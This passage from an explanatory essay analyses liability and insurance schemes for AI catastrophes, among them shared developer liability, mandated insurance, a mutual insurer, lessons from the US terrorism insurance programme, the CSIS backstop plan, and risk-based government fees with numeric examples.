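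Friedman thinks developers might also share tools for controlling their models, because a tool that made a competitor safer would reduce everyone's expected bill. He suggests an explicit exemption from antitrust law so that they can make safety agreements without fear of prosecution. The exemption could also make collusion easier. Developers that are allowed to agree to delay a dangerous model might also agree to delay a cheap one, or set a safety standard that a new competitor can't afford to meet. They would also have a respectable reason to keep small companies out, because they would have to pay for a small company's disaster.

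Shared liability could also unite developers against victims. At present, a competitor might be willing to testify that a developer ignored a well-known precaution. If that competitor had to pay $50bn towards a large award, it would want the developer to win. Friedman notes that his scheme needs effective liability law, since developers would have little reason to fear sharing damages that courts rarely award.

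Moral hazard seems less of a problem. Under Friedman's preferred rule, the other developers pay only after the responsible developer has run out of money, so it loses as much as it would under ordinary liability. He considers an earlier trigger for when bankruptcy would do harm, for example by letting a less careful company buy the failed developer's technology. The rescued developer would then have to repay the others over time. Even so, developers would learn from an earlier trigger that some of them are too important to fail.

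### A narrow mandate and a broad one

A mutual insurer would collect the developers' money before a disaster. In Trout's preferred version, the law would require only the few frontier developers to buy insurance, and only against specified catastrophes. Each would need at least about $2bn of cover from an insurer with a strong financial rating. The policies could not exclude critical infrastructure failures or biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear harms, which insurers usually leave out.

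Trout contrasts this with a mandate that sounds more demanding because it would cover every AI developer and every business that deploys AI. They would have to insure against a wide range of harms, with a limit of about $100m. Insurers could write their own exclusions, and developers could buy cover from captives, which are insurers they own. Trout expects insurers to compete for this business by charging too little, and to wait for claims before working out the risk. He also expects that they would exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed, and that the largest developers would use captives, so no outsider would judge their risk.

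Private insurers probably wouldn't sell what the narrow mandate requires. From his conversations with them, Trout thinks a few might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover at 6% to 10% of the limit, but the market would fail somewhere above $500m. A $2bn policy at those rates would cost $120m to $200m a year. Legislators would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual, and threaten to force insurance companies into a joint pool if the developers didn't. The pool is a threat because Trout expects it to charge more than the mutual and do less to prevent accidents.

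A mutual returns its surplus to its members, and refunds proportional to premiums shrink the difference in what members pay for different risks. Suppose A and B could each cause a $2bn disaster, with the same probabilities as before, and the mutual charges $150m a year to insure A and $168m to insure B. The $18m difference matches the difference in expected harm. If there are no claims and the mutual refunds 90% of each premium, the developer pays $15m for A or $16.8m for B. The gap is then only $1.8m, so a developer that earns $2m more from B will keep B. If the mutual instead refunded about $143m to every member, the gap would stay at $18m.

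The mutual would also start with less than half the money needed for one full claim, since five members paying $150m each would contribute $750m in the first year. Until it built up reserves, it would have to buy reinsurance or be able to demand more from its members, and the second option would look much like Friedman's shared liability.

The required $2bn is about 1.5% of the funds Anthropic held in June, so the mandate would do little to help victims of the largest disasters. Trout values the mandate mainly for the insurer's scrutiny. He accepts that effective private oversight might discourage governments from developing their own expertise. He is less worried that insurers would lobby to shrink developers' liability, citing a study of American tort reforms in the 1970s and 1980s that found little sign that insurers had influenced them.

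### Terrorism insurance after September 2001

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers had hardly considered the danger of terrorism and generally gave it silent coverage in ordinary commercial policies, at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5bn, out of total damage of about $80bn. Insurers then excluded terrorism or raised their prices steeply. Trout reports that the price of each dollar of cover at O'Hare airport in Chicago rose more than 275-fold.

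Many loan agreements required borrowers to have terrorism cover, so building projects stopped when that cover disappeared, according to Insurance Journal's *Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Introduced in Senate Committee* (2026). Trout and colleagues fear the same could happen with AI. After a disaster, insurers would rush to exclude AI from their policies, and businesses that couldn't get cover would stop using it, even for purposes unrelated to the disaster.

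Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. Commercial insurers must offer terrorism cover, though customers don't have to buy it, and the government shares the losses from any attack that the Treasury certifies as terrorism. Under the terms Congress renewed in 2019, the industry's losses must exceed $200m before the government pays anything. Each insurer then bears losses up to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant types of insurance, and the government pays 80% of the rest. The scheme covers at most $100bn of losses a year.

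An insurer that collected $1bn in those premiums and faces $1.2bn in claims pays the first $200m. Of the remaining $1bn, the government pays $800m and the insurer $200m, so the insurer pays $400m in all. It paid the government nothing in advance for this help. The Treasury can, and sometimes must, recover some of its money later through a surcharge on commercial policies, but the surcharge is the same percentage for a safe building as for a vulnerable one.

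According to the U.S. Treasury, one purpose of the programme is to let the private market stabilise and build its own capacity. Congress has renewed it four times, and in June 2026 the House voted to extend it from the end of 2027 to the end of 2034, according to InsureReinsure's *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034* (2026). The market still depends on it. When the programme briefly lapsed in December 2014, exclusions that insurers had already filed with state regulators took effect automatically, according to *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*, from Senator Crapo's office. Many insurers have now filed AI exclusions too.

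The programme could pay for an AI-assisted attack only if the Treasury certified it as terrorism, and the Treasury did not certify even the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013. An accident caused by a model would not qualify. FDD (2026) argues that the programme is poorly suited to cyber risk for similar reasons and calls for a separate federal scheme to cover it.

### The CSIS plan

*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that Congress prepare a backstop for AI disasters. It would have layers like those of the Price-Anderson Act: about $500m from private insurers, then an industry pool in the low tens of billions, then the government. The law would have to specify in advance what kind of model failure triggers the backstop, how large the losses must be, and which official decides. CSIS warns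 that otherwise lawsuits over the trigger could take up the programme's first ten years.

The backstop would come after three cheaper measures. The government would collect confidential, voluntary reports of minor AI incidents and require reports of severe ones in areas such as healthcare. State insurance regulators would agree on how broad AI exclusions may be and set a deadline for insurers to say whether each policy covers AI. Governments would license independent organisations to check AI systems against published standards. Connecticut has passed a law for a voluntary pilot of such licensing, starting in July 2027.

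The order makes sense because an insurer can't charge a riskier developer more without this kind of information. The licensing proposal deserves some caution, since Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea, also sponsored the CSIS research. Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own checkers, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the financial crisis of 2007–08. CSIS replies that the checkers would need a public licence, whereas the rating agencies had no supervisor. It adds that the Connecticut and Ohio bills bar checkers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check. A checker could still lose customers by being strict.

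CSIS argues that the backstop would cost nothing if private insurers manage without it, because it would never pay out. That is true of government spending, but the promise to pay can still change what developers do.

### What a free promise does to the choice of model

Suppose that models A and B could each cause a $10bn disaster, with the same probabilities as before, and that B earns $20m a year more. Leaving out the industry pool, private insurance covers the first $500m at a risk-based premium, and the government covers the other $9.5bn for free. B's premium is $4.5m a year higher, which is less than the extra $20m it earns, so the developer chooses B. The government cover is a subsidy worth $95m a year for B, the riskier model, and only $9.5m for A.

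A developer rich enough to pay the whole $10bn would have chosen A without the backstop, because B would have added $90m a year to its expected liability. The free backstop increases danger by leading this developer to choose B. A developer with only $100m would have chosen B anyway, so the backstop helps its victims and does little to further weaken its incentive to be careful. The money Anthropic and OpenAI have raised is therefore a reason to be more careful about offering them a free backstop.

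Trout and colleagues call the American terrorism insurance programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. Moral hazard seems a greater danger with AI, because a developer decides which model to build and release, whereas the owner of an office tower can hire guards but doesn't control whether terrorists attack it.

Refusing to offer a backstop doesn't entirely solve the problem. After a large enough disaster, a government will almost certainly help the victims and may rescue companies that the economy depends on. It can't convincingly promise otherwise, as Trout points out, so developers may already be counting on a rescue they haven't paid for. A government that expects to pay anyway would do better to charge for the cover. Britain has done something like this with terrorism since 1993. Insurers pay premiums to a common pool, Pool Re, which pays the government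 for its guarantee.

### Government premiums that depend on risk

A fee corrects the developer's choice only if it varies with danger. The American government used to charge nuclear plants for its cover at a fixed rate per unit of maximum power. An operator could lower that fee by building a smaller reactor, but not by running a reactor more carefully. Trout considers compensation funds with flat levies worse for safety than any other form of insurance. His example is the American oil spill fund, which gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel of oil.

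In 2024 he proposed that frontier developers pay the government a fee before each large training run. To set the fee, the government would survey independent experts and the developers about the chance of various disasters. It would score their answers with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method in which people give their own answer, predict how others will answer, and earn rewards for answers that prove more common than predicted.

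Suppose respondents are asked whether a certain kind of model has more than a 1% chance of causing a disaster. On average they predict that 15% will say yes, and 30% do. Those who said yes score the natural logarithm of 30/15, or 0.69, and those who said no score the natural logarithm of 70/85, or −0.19. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Someone who believes the answer is yes will then expect more people to say yes than the average respondent predicts, so she expects a higher score if she answers honestly.

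A developer would also have a reason to understate the risk, because a lower estimate would reduce its fee. Trout suggests ignoring each developer's own estimate when setting its fee, but a developer could then gain by exaggerating the danger of its competitors' models. He would also include more independent experts than developers. The experts have less reason to lie but know less about the models.

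Another weakness is that his sample question ties the likelihood of a disaster only to the computing power used to train a model. A fee based on the answer would discourage very large training runs, but A and B would pay the same if they needed equal computing power. Trout finds the same fault in the old nuclear fee. To distinguish A from B, the survey would have to cover each developer's methods and safeguards, and the experts would need to have seen them.

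Unlike the other proposals, a fee of this kind could put a price on the risk of human extinction. No government could compensate anyone afterwards, but it could collect the fee beforehand, in effect as a tax on the risk. The fee also wouldn't require a smaller failure to happen first, as punitive damages for near misses do.

Trout would spend the money on safety research and let developers' donations decide which projects get it. The government would top up each project's funding to the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If five developers gave $1m each, the government would add $20m, for a total of $25m. If one developer gave $5m alone, the government would add nothing. This favours research that several developers find useful, which a single company has little reason to fund. A developer could get a larger top-up by routing one donation through several friendly organisations,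 and Trout accepts that the scheme would need protection against such fraud.
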